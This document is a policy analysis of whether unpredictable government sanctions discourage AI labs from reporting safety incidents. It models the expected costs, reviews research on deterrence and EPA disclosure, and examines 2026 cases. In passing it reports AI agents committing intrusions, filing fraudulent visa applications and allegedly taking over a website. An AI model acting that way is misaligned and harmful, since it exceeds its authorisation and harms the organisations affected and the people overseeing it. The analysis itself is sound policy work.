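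The weight of 0.005 is arbitrary, and it makes the lab extremely cautious about large losses. By this formula, a 50% chance of losing 1,000 is worse than losing 1,000 for certain. But the conclusion holds with a weight one tenth as large. With the lottery applied to both groups and a 0.3 chance of detection, reporting then costs 34.8 and silence costs 34.0, so the lab still hides the incident, but by a small margin.

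Unknown odds can produce the same result even if the lab is not risk-averse. Suppose the lab knows only that the chance of the extreme sanction after a report is between 1% and 3%, and it plans for 3%. The average sanction after a report is then 30, which brings the total expected loss from reporting to 35, more than the 30 the lab expects to lose by staying silent.

When a lab doesn't know the odds of punishment, a single case can also change its estimate of the risk sharply. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 90% chance that the government severely punishes 2% of reporters, and a 10% chance that it severely punishes half of them. The lab's overall estimate of its own risk is then about 7%. If it sees one reporter punished severely, that estimate rises to about 37%, because such a case is far more likely under a government that punishes half of reporters. Five more companies would have to report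 without severe punishment before the estimate fell back to where it began. If the lab had been certain that the odds were 2%, the case would not have changed its estimate.

Uncertainty about detection has the opposite effect, because it matters only to a lab that is thinking of hiding an incident. *Ambiguity and legal compliance* reports a survey in which 1,147 experienced drivers watched videos of a speeding car. The survey found that drivers would speed less when they were less sure of their chance of being caught. This effect was strongest when they thought the chance was low. If executives react as drivers do, doubt about detection would help most with incidents that a lab expects nobody to find, such as a secret copy of its weights.

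*Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* reports similar evidence about the size of fines from an experiment on lying, which is closer to concealment than speeding is. Giving participants only partial information about the possible fines, in particular the minimum, discouraged lying more than giving them full information.

### Openness towards investors

Nagar, Schoenfeld and Wellman (2019) found in *The effect of economic policy uncertainty on investor information asymmetry* that managers volunteer more information when government economic policy is uncertain. This is evidence from financial markets against the idea that companies disclose less when government is unpredictable. The gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share also widens at such times, a sign that some traders fear others know more than they do. The extra disclosure offset only part of this widening.

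Related studies mostly find more voluntary disclosure too, though its content shifts. *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* found that managers gave fewer earnings forecasts in uncertain periods but more forecasts of other kinds. *Political Uncertainty and Firm Disclosure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) found that managers made more voluntary filings in the months before an election, while investors learned less from the mandatory ones. This matters for the design of compulsory reports, because a company can comply and still disclose little.

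The finding closest to incident reporting comes from *Impact of Economic Policy Uncertainty on Disclosure and Pricing of Earnings News*, which covers 2,973 firms between 1990 and 2016. Firms were more likely to disclose bad news and losses when policy uncertainty was high. Some managers may have timed these disclosures so they could blame the government.

These studies weaken the third premise, because they show that openness can become more valuable in uncertain times. But a company has a reason to reassure investors, who can mark down its shares if it stays silent and can't fine it for what it tells them. Policy uncertainty also mostly concerns matters such as taxes and trade, which don't depend on what the company discloses. A lab that reports an incident, by contrast, gives information to the body that may punish it. With the lottery applied to both groups and a 0.3 chance of detection,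 reporting costs 123 and silence costs 69.9, so the lab would report only if reassuring investors were worth more than 53 to it.

Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2017) studied the threat of lawsuits, which is closer to a sanction. US states introduced, at different times, laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue managers on a company's behalf. Companies then issued more earnings forecasts and voluntary filings, and wrote longer discussions of their results. The change came from firms that had faced a higher risk of such lawsuits and had more uncertain operations, which suggests that they had been disclosing less because of legal risk. It also came from firms where lawsuits had been an important check on managers, so some may have disclosed more to compensate for losing it. The laws reduced legal risk without necessarily making it more predictable, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of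 predictability.

### When good conduct is no protection

A company may not know whether officials will decide it broke a rule, or how much they would fine it. Craswell and Calfee (1986) showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too much care or too little. If a company doesn't know exactly what the law requires, extra care lowers its chance of being found in violation, so it has a reason to do more than the law requires. But uncertainty also means that some careless companies escape punishment and some careful ones are punished, so care protects a company less and it has less reason to be careful.

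Suppose a lab can spend 10, 20 or 30 on reviewing its logs, and pays a sanction of 100 if officials decide it spent too little. Each cell is the spending plus the average sanction.

| Lab spends | Standard known to be 20 | Standard slightly uncertain | Standard very uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 + 100 = 110 | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 + 55 = 65 |
| 20 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 20 + 50 = 70 |
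| 30 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 30 + 45 = 75 |

The lab spends 20 when it knows the standard, 30 when it is slightly unsure, and only 10 when the outcome is almost random. A vague definition of a reportable incident could affect reporting in the same way. Labs that are slightly unsure would report doubtful cases to be safe. If officials' decisions looked almost random, an extra report would hardly change a lab's chance of a sanction, so the lab would have little reason to send one.

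Feess and colleagues tested a case in which innocent people could be fined. They divided 144 participants into pairs. One member of each pair could take 2,400 points meant for a charity, and the other could impose a fine if the points disappeared. In some rounds, points that nobody had taken had a 50% chance of disappearing, and the second participant couldn't tell whether they had been taken. With a low fine, 17% took the points when a disappearance proved theft, and 78% did when it might have been chance. With a fine three times as large, the share who took them was 8% when a disappearance proved theft and 44% when it might have been chance.

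Uncertainty increased wrongdoing in this experiment but reduced it in the shekel experiment, where the students could always avoid a fine by behaving well. Here, people who behaved well might be fined anyway. Uncertainty also made the participants who decided on fines reluctant to impose them. With the larger fine, 83% would punish when theft was certain and only 31% when it wasn't. Taking the points was also easier to excuse, because the charity might lose them anyway. Reluctance to punish can't be the whole explanation, because in a version that fixed the number of punishers at seven out of twelve, the share who took the points under the low fine still rose from 6% to 34%.

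Standard theory treats fining the innocent and missing the guilty as equally damaging, because the reason to behave well is the gap between the expected fines for the two groups. Suppose the fine is 100, and half of the guilty and none of the innocent pay it, so the gap is 50. The gap shrinks to 30 if officials also fine a fifth of the innocent, or if they instead catch only three in ten of the guilty. But in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) fixed both error rates in advance and found that punishing the innocent weakened deterrence more. If the same is true of companies, punishing labs that report incidents would discourage reporting more than failing to catch labs that hide them.

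### Punishing a company for who it is

Political hostility doesn't always change a lab's decision to report. The earlier lab that cares only about averages loses 25 by reporting and 30 by staying silent. Suppose officials who dislike it cancel contracts worth 60 whatever it does, but treat its incidents like any other lab's. It now loses 85 by reporting and 90 by staying silent. The lab is much worse off, but it still reports, because it loses the contracts either way.

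A lab has no reason to report an incident if hostile officials won't give it any leniency for doing so. If they would charge it 100 for any incident they learn of, whether or not the lab reported it, reporting costs 105 and silence costs 30. If they would find a reason to charge it 100 even without knowing of an incident, silence costs 100, which is still 5 less than reporting. Better detection wouldn't help in either case, because a lab certain to be caught would still pay only 100 for staying silent.

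A report can also give officials a pretext for punishing the lab. Suppose they want to bar it from contracts worth 500 but need a justification that would survive in court. If they learn of an incident, there is a 50% chance they will use it, so reporting adds an expected loss of 250, for a total expected cost of 275. Silence has an expected cost of 105 (0.3 × 350), because the lab risks the ordinary sanction and the lost contracts only if the incident comes to light. The lab would report only if it put the probability of detection above about 0.79. This danger is greatest when courts partly restrain the government, because officials who can punish a lab without giving a reason gain little from its report.

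Favoured labs may hide incidents too. If a lab's friends in government would penalise it only 20 for a concealed incident, it loses an average of 6 by staying silent and 25 by reporting. But those friends can lose office. If the lab expects a hidden incident to surface under a less friendly government that would penalise it 100, its average loss from silence is 30 again, so it has a reason to report while its friends can still be lenient. A disfavoured lab has a reason to delay reporting until the government changes.

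A punishment's effect on other labs depends on why they think the government imposed it. If officials openly punish a company for its politics, a lab on good terms with them learns little about its own risk. If officials present the same punishment as a response to a safety incident, every lab has to consider whether they would respond to its own report the same way. Officials may therefore deter more companies from reporting incidents when they hide a political motive than when they admit it.

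## How governments treated labs that reported in 2026

A lab deciding whether to report an incident can look at how governments treated the labs that reported before it. In 2026 those labs received questions, public criticism and demands for more openness. As far as the public record shows, nobody had fined them by early December. That is only limited comfort to the next lab, which needs to know why they got off lightly and whether it would too. Four questions help to judge how predictable a government's response was:

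- Had the government published the rule before the incident?
- Had it stated the sanction for breaking the rule?
- Which officials could impose a sanction?
- Did the company's treatment depend on its conduct?

### The US government's changing position

On 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the government would not give AI labs a "liability shield", or protection from legal responsibility for what their models do. *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. His position was stern but fairly predictable, because it left ordinary liability law in place for every lab. It also meant that labs couldn't reduce their exposure to lawsuits by reporting incidents.

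The week before, President Donald Trump had written that the United States already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His position was less predictable because a lab can't look up what that power consists of or when he would use it. In the same post he mocked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called on labs to slow down, so a lab might also suspect that its opinions would count against it.

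AI chief executives signed an accord with Trump the same month. Trump called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Such an agreement sets no penalty that a lab could plan for and gives it no protection in court.

The first US response aimed at reporting itself came after Anthropic's disclosures in October. On 8 October the company told the State Department about the visa applications its model had filed, and the next day it briefed the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. Its leaders replied in public within hours. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the whole statement. The leaders described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help anyone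 it had harmed. They also told every AI company that reporting and repairing incidents was "not optional" and that they would not tolerate late notification.

Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders named no penalty or means of enforcement. The leaders also did not specify what a lab would need to know to comply, such as which events count as incidents and how soon to report them. "Immediately" could mean soon after the event or soon after the lab discovers it. The task force understood that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic's report of the visa application from May was therefore roughly two weeks late counting from discovery and about five months late counting from the event. The demand for full public openness also conflicted with the affected organisations' requests that Anthropic not name them.

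The leaders threatened labs that report late but offered nothing to labs that report promptly. The threat raises the expected penalty for concealment, which favours reporting, but labs still don't know what penalty they would face after reporting. Anthropic had come forward on its own, and the leaders criticised it by name.

They also hold very different powers. Jay Clayton is the director of national intelligence. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Scott Kupor runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael is an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Each official who hears of an incident might add a penalty. Suppose a report reaches four agencies, and each has a separate 2% chance of imposing a sanction of 1,000. The average total sanction is 80, compared with 20 if only one agency hears of it, so a lab that expects to lose 30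 by staying silent will not report.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. Stan reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. Michael took on building a channel for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards). The task force had declared reporting compulsory before it had a system for receiving reports.

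In November the administration turned towards easing labs' liability, and a memorandum on a safe harbour followed in December. Bessent had refused a liability shield less than three months earlier.

When policy changes this fast, labs have a reason to delay reporting. Suppose a lab that reports now would lose 25 (20 from a sanction and 5 from other losses), and it sees an even chance that the sanction will fall to 5 within ten weeks. If it waits ten weeks and then reports, it expects to lose 17.5, but if someone discovers the incident first, it will lose 100. Waiting has the lower expected loss if the chance of discovery during those ten weeks is below about 9%.

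### Europe, Australia and Philadelphia

Labs can better predict how the European Union will treat them. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For a lab with yearly sales of $20 billion, such a fine can't exceed $600 million. This cap rules out the extreme sanctions that would most discourage a cautious lab from reporting.

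Labs can't easily tell which events the Act covers, because it doesn't make clear how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although it was in contact with the AI Office about it. OpenAI did send an incident report about its agents' alleged takeover of a German website in May, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the company thought only the German case was serious enough to report or used the vague threshold as an excuse.

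On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and about Claude's intrusions into three other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient.

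The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, although some headlines reported an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The legal basis is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and both sets of incidents happened during tests. The sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

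OpenAI and Anthropic, the two known recipients of the requests, had announced their own involvement. Google had not done so until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it. The Commission may have had good reasons to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, since their cases came out earlier and Gemini had stopped once it was clear that the companies were real. It is too early to call the requests a penalty for candour, but a lab comparing the three cases could see them that way. The Commission could make this less likely by explaining its choice.

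In Australia and Philadelphia, the sanction was mainly public blame, from Prime Minister Albanese and the police department respectively. Both companies had been slow to report, so the blame was partly tied to their conduct, and other labs could learn from it to report sooner. But no rule determines how much blame a company will get. A prime minister speaking at the United Nations can damage a company's reputation far more than a city police department can, and a lab can't know beforehand which to expect. The Australian government also had to table its messages about the case in parliament, so a lab that writes to officials there now has to consider that the public may read its messages.

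### Anthropic and the Department of War

In March 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contract terms. This was the heaviest known sanction the US government imposed on a lab that year, and it did not follow an incident report. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces an April court order that attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal in that dispute.

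The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute developed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of these limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

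On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The department made its formal determination on 3 March.

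Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the company wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Anthropic said that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. It also showed that it can't reach or alter a model once the department has installed it.

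Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The California court ruled on 27 August, almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. It found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. The evidence included an email Michael sent to Amodei the day after the formal determination, in which he wrote that the two sides were "very close".

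The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was reviewing the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority ruled this way because it found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered permitted. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion. The fear has some basis, since a company that trains a model can shape what it will refuse, and testers might not notice. But the California court observed that the department tests each new Claude model before using it, and that the government's record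 contained no discussion of why those tests would be insufficient.

For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

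The dispute may still affect what labs tell the government about safety. In January Amodei told the department that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Telling the government where a model fails resembles reporting a dangerous flaw. Officials punished Anthropic for refusing their terms and, in the California court's view, for criticising them in public, not for the information itself. Hegseth had called its concerns "understandable" before he set the deadline. Even so, a lab could conclude that telling the Pentagon about a weakness may start a dispute it will lose.

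Michael's memo gives a more direct reason for caution. In it, he held against Anthropic that someone in its leadership had questioned the use of its technology in a military operation. He later explained that he meant an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor. The government's record does not show whether the executive was worried about the ethics of the operation or Claude's ability to do the job. If the worry was about Claude's ability, the department treated a safety question as a sign of hostility. Michael is also building the channel for labs' incident reports, so Anthropic would be reporting its failures to the official who wrote the memo against it.

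The possible losses were also large compared with the agreement Anthropic had been arguing over, which was worth at most $200 million. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The law at issue in the California case allows the secretary to exclude a supplier from certain sensitive systems. Hegseth's order to contractors went well beyond that, so a lab that had read the law beforehand would have underestimated the sanction.

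Other labs may not have changed their expectations much. Officials were open about their quarrel with Anthropic, so a lab that accepted the Pentagon's terms could assume it was safe. But some employees of OpenAI and Google evidently saw a wider danger, because they filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The California court also recorded that the government's actions had discouraged others from speaking. That concerned public speech, but a lab might be equally cautious about incident reports.

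### Whether officials were learning

The US government may have changed its policy between September and December simply because it was learning about a new problem. Officials had no experience of AI agents that break into other organisations, so their first position was unlikely to be right. On this reading, Bessent stated a general principle before the government received the October reports. The task force then reacted to a specific case, commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, and began work on a reporting channel. When officials considered what would persuade labs to use the channel, they had reason to reconsider liability.

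Officials would likely write new rules that apply to every company and respond to new facts if they are learning, and make decisions that vary by company if they are punishing selectively.

| Government action | Rule published beforehand | Sanction stated | Who could impose it | Link to conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bessent's refusal of a liability shield | Yes, ordinary liability law | No fixed amount | Mainly courts | The same law for every lab |
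| Super Intelligence Force's statement | No | No | Unclear | Threatened late reporters; no reward for prompt ones |
| EU requests for information | Yes, but its scope is disputed | Up to 3% of yearly sales | European Commission | Too early to tell |
| Criticism in Australia and Philadelphia | No rule on blame | No | Any official | Both companies had been slow |
| Pentagon's designation of Anthropic | Yes, but not for the full ban on business with contractors | Exclusion from certain systems; officials went further | President and secretary of war | Courts disagree |

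The October statement fits the learning explanation well. It applied to all AI companies and responded to facts that were new to the task force. Its vagueness is understandable because officials wrote it within hours. The EU's conduct fits even better because the AI Office asked questions before making accusations and acted under a published law.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic is hard to explain as a result of learning. Nothing new about Claude's security had come to light beforehand, and the department had earlier granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In April, Anthropic held what it called productive talks with White House officials about its Mythos model. Officials may have sincerely distrusted a supplier that wouldn't accept their terms, as the appeals court's majority believed. But they were reacting to the company's attitude, which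 doesn't show other labs how the government will treat an incident.

A lab deciding today about reporting faces an unknown sanction whether officials are learning or being arbitrary. But if they are learning, each case makes later ones easier to predict, at least when officials publish what they decided and why. A lab that reported in October had no published explanation to consult.

### Whether labs reported less

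Disclosures rose during 2026, the opposite of what we would expect if unpredictable punishment makes labs hide incidents. On 9 October, Curi and colleagues noted that the big AI companies had been publishing more and more posts about their models' misbehaviour for several weeks. By then Trump had threatened the industry, Bessent had refused a liability shield, and Anthropic had lost in the appeals court.

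Of all the labs, Anthropic fits least well with the claim that unpredictable punishment leads labs to hide incidents. It had more reason than any other lab to distrust the administration, yet it reported the visa applications to the State Department 13 days after the appeals court ruled against it. The chance that someone else would discover the incidents doesn't seem to have been high, since the State Department had processed none of the applications and the false tip had looked like a message from a member of the public. Anthropic also didn't become noticeably slower to report. It had disclosed its fourth intrusion between nine and 39 days after finding it in August, and it reported the October cases within about two and a half weeks of discovery.

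However, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of willingness to report, because it also depends on how many incidents labs have found. Suppose labs know of ten incidents in the spring and report six, and a large search then raises the number they know of to 30, of which they report 12. Disclosures have doubled, but the share reported has fallen from 60% to 40%. Labs did search much harder from July onwards. Several of the cases they announced in the autumn dated from months earlier, so part of the rise came from a backlog of older incidents.

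Labs also had other reasons to disclose, which could have outweighed any fear of punishment. Press exposure clearly mattered for Google. Of the seven cases in the earlier table, labs alone first revealed three, Anthropic and the police revealed one on the same day, and outsiders first revealed the other three. Nothing indicates that a journalist prompted Anthropic's October reports, but a company that has seen its rivals' secrets come out may think its own are more likely to be exposed.

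Labs may also have reported incidents because of legal duties in California and the EU. Those duties might explain OpenAI's report on the German website, but they don't explain why labs published long accounts on their own websites, since the EU duty is to inform the AI Office. If legal duties were the reason, OpenAI would probably also have filed a formal report on RubyGems, which it failed to do. OpenAI made its announcement about Hugging Face in July, before the AI Office could enforce anything, although it would have known that those powers were coming.

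A lab that plans to sell shares to the public has to tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it leaves out an important incident. This gives the lab a reason to publish bad news before it prices the shares. The same pressure would apply whether the government was friendly or hostile, so a lab could become more open for investors' sake while becoming more afraid of officials.

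Competition for trust probably explains more of Anthropic's behaviour. It began its first large review after OpenAI's announcement, when customers were likely to ask whether Claude had done anything similar. The quarrel with the Pentagon may have strengthened this motive. The government had defended its ban by arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and it would have had much better evidence for that argument if officials had later caught the company hiding its model's use of a government website. Government hostility can therefore make both reporting and concealing an incident riskier, and a disfavoured lab may decide that it can't risk being caught concealing one.

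The cases involve only three companies, which differ in many ways besides their relations with the government. Officials had punished Anthropic the most, and it was one of the most forthcoming labs, but it also markets itself on safety and might have disclosed even more under a government it trusted. The cases show that erratic punishment doesn't silence labs completely, but it may still keep them from reporting some incidents, especially those that nobody else is likely to discover, such as stolen weights or an unused dangerous capability.

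They also can't show how labs responded to the Super Intelligence Force's demand, because the last of them became public on 9 October, the day the Force issued it. To measure that response, researchers would need records that only the labs have. They would have to compare how long labs took to report incidents discovered before and after that date, and include incidents the labs never reported.

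## Setting the penalty for a company that reports

A government can remove much of a lab's uncertainty by publishing the penalty for a reported incident in advance. The penalty has to be low enough that labs will report, but lowering it further gives them less reason to prevent incidents.

### The highest sanction a lab will accept

For a lab that cares only about averages, the reporting sum sets an upper limit on the sanction after a report:

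r < p × S − k

In the base case, the detection probability is 0.3, the sanction for concealment is 100 and the other costs of reporting come to 5. The limit, or leniency ceiling, is therefore 0.3 × 100 − 5 = 25. A lab that dislikes risk would accept somewhat more, as long as the sanction is certain.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes to light | Ceiling if concealment costs 100 | Ceiling if concealment costs 250 | Ceiling if concealment costs 500 |
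|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 70 | 145 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 220 | 445 |

At a detection probability of 0.05, even full immunity only makes the lab indifferent, so the government has to do more to make it prefer reporting. It can lower the other costs of reporting, for example by keeping reports out of lawsuits. It can also raise the detection probability to 0.25 or the penalty for concealment to 500, and either change raises the ceiling on the penalty for reporting to 20. Raising the penalty for concealment stops helping once it exceeds what the lab can pay, so a penalty of 500 deters a lab worth 200 no more than a penalty of 200 does. The government could also pay for reports, but a lab might then profit from its own failures.

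Imposing the same sanction for every reported incident is wasteful. Suppose labs know of ten incidents, with detection probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If the sanction after a report is 20, labs disclose the eight incidents with a probability above 0.25. Immunity for every report would lead labs to disclose the other two, but would give up sanctions worth 160 on the eight they would have reported anyway. Reserving immunity for incidents that are hard to detect makes more sense. It sacrifices little deterrence, because a lab that hid an incident with a 0.05 chance of discovery would expect to lose only 5.

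Officials can't observe how likely an incident was to be detected, but they can ask who else had evidence of it. A rule could grant full immunity for reporting stolen weights and newly found dangerous capabilities, and only partly reduce the penalty when an outsider holds records of the incident. This test is imperfect because a victim can hold the evidence without recognising it, as the Philadelphia police did.

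### The EPA's nine conditions

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered leniency to companies that report their own violations since 1995. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), usually called the Audit Policy, splits a fine into two parts. The "economic benefit" is what the company saved or gained by breaking the rule, and the rest, which EPA calls the gravity-based penalty, is punishment. EPA waives all of the punishment if the company meets nine conditions:

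1. It found the violation through an audit or a systematic compliance programme.
2. No law, permit or settlement required the monitoring that revealed the violation.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law says so.
4. It did so before an investigation began, a third party complained or gave notice of a lawsuit, a whistleblower told the government, or a regulator was about to find out.
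5. It corrected the violation within 60 days, or told EPA in writing that it needed longer, and it remedied any harm.
6. It agreed in writing to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that site within three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's sites within five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not break the terms of an order or settlement.
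9. It cooperated with EPA.

A company that fails only the first condition, because it found the violation by chance, has its punishment reduced by 75%. EPA also generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that meets the other eight conditions, though it may still recommend prosecuting individuals.

A 75% reduction in the punitive part of a fine may not be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a fine of 100 consists of 10 in economic benefit and 90 in punishment. A company that meets all nine conditions pays 10, well under the base-case ceiling of 25. A company that misses the first condition pays 10 plus a quarter of 90, or 32.5, which is above the ceiling, so it does better to stay silent.

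Several of the conditions would work badly for AI labs. If a law required labs to review their agents' logs, the voluntary-monitoring condition would rule out leniency for nearly everything those reviews uncovered. EPA grants leniency when the law requires a company to report a violation but not to look for it. A rule for labs would also have to cover violations found through required reviews.

The exclusion of repeat violations could punish a lab for searching thoroughly. Anthropic had already announced three intrusions when it found a fourth. Under a similar exclusion, it might have been denied leniency for the fourth because it had received leniency for the first three. A fairer rule would count an incident as a repeat only if it happened after the lab had time to fix the original problem.

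EPA denies leniency in cases of serious harm, which governments most need to hear about. A lab may also be unable to tell whether it qualifies, because when model weights are stolen, nobody yet knows what the thief will do with them. EPA noted in 2000 that it had never used this exclusion to refuse a disclosure, but companies with serious violations may not have come forward. A lab could more easily tell whether an exclusion for deliberate wrongdoing applied to it. EPA has one for criminal cases, where it withholds leniency if senior managers knowingly took part in violations or turned a blind eye to them.

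The deadline is better designed. The 21 days start when any employee has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation "has, or may have, occurred", and EPA advises companies in doubt to disclose and let officials decide. Under this rule, OpenAI would have missed the deadline in the Medicare case by at least eight days. Rewarding early notice of a possible incident also prevents a lab from using an unfinished inquiry as an excuse for delay. But 21 days is far too long for a victim who has to replace stolen passwords, so labs would need a much shorter deadline for telling the people affected. EPA will also extend the deadline for audits of many sites if it and the company agree on the scope and timing beforehand. Similar terms would suit a lab that plans to search millions of old test runs.

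EPA still offers the same penalty reductions on the same nine conditions. Companies now file through an online portal, and EPA has written special terms for new owners who want to correct violations they inherited. *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration* (D'Angelo and Green, 2025) describes a shift from adversarial enforcement towards cooperation and voluntary disclosure. If that shift means fewer inspections, companies could disclose less, because the leniency ceiling falls when violations are less likely to be detected.

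### What companies disclosed

By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and EPA judged the policy a success. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared 137 disclosure cases from 1994 to 1999, covering about 3,400 violations, with EPA's ordinary enforcement cases from the same years. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those in the enforcement cases. The average fine, before any reduction for disclosing, was $5,674 per disclosed violation, compared with $17,800 in EPA's own administrative proceedings and $527,236 in court cases.

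A few bulk disclosures account for much of the total. The telephone company GTE, for instance, disclosed that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites. But paperwork violations are still the most common kind when only the first violation in each case is counted.

The structure of the discount may explain this pattern. Let F be the fine, x the share of it that is punishment, and p the chance of being caught. A company that reports pays F(1 − x), and one that stays silent expects to pay pF. A company therefore reports only if x is greater than 1 − p. When p is 0.3, punishment has to make up more than 70% of the fine. Doubling the fine doesn't help, because it doubles both amounts. A company saves little money by neglecting a form, so nearly all of the fine is punishment. It may save a great deal by not treating its waste, and EPA can still collect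 that saving after a disclosure. In GTE's case the punishment was $2.38 million and the economic benefit was $52,264.

Pfaff and Sanchirico knew the economic benefit in only eight cases. In six of them, it was about 2% of the fine or less, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Missing paperwork may also be cheaper to find than a leak, and disclosing a leak is more likely to bring a private lawsuit. Whatever the cause, a government that offers labs a similar discount should expect to hear mostly about minor incidents, so it shouldn't judge the scheme by the number of reports.

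Companies that disclose may also face fewer inspections. In *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, Stafford (2007) studied about 631,000 US facilities that handle hazardous waste, 325 of which disclosed a violation in 2001. She estimated how disclosure changed a facility's chance of inspection in 2002. Her estimate accounted for facilities having more reason to disclose when they expect an inspection.

| Typical facility in each group | Chance of inspection with no disclosure | Chance of inspection after a disclosure |
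|---|---|---|
| All facilities | 1.87% | 0.04% |
| No violation detected from 1997 to 2001 | 1.57% | 0.12% |
| At least one violation detected from 1997 to 2001 | 15.33% | 0.08% |

The reduction is large, averaging about four-fifths across all facilities, though the exact figures are somewhat uncertain because so few facilities disclosed. Facilities with poor records gained most. Stafford warns that a company could disclose something minor and use the resulting "enforcement holiday" to commit worse violations.

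Disclosure was also rare. In 2001, about five facilities in 10,000 disclosed a violation, while regulators found violations at about 100 in 10,000 despite inspecting only 3% of facilities. State laws that protected disclosers from civil penalties increased disclosure, but laws that only kept audit documents confidential had no significant effect, which suggests that companies worried more about penalties than about keeping their audits confidential.

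Whether fewer inspections are a mistake depends on how disclosers behave afterwards. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and concluded that the lighter scrutiny was justified. Some of these companies may have decided to clean up before they disclosed, so the policy didn't necessarily cause the improvement. Either way, the disclosure helps inspectors decide where to go next.

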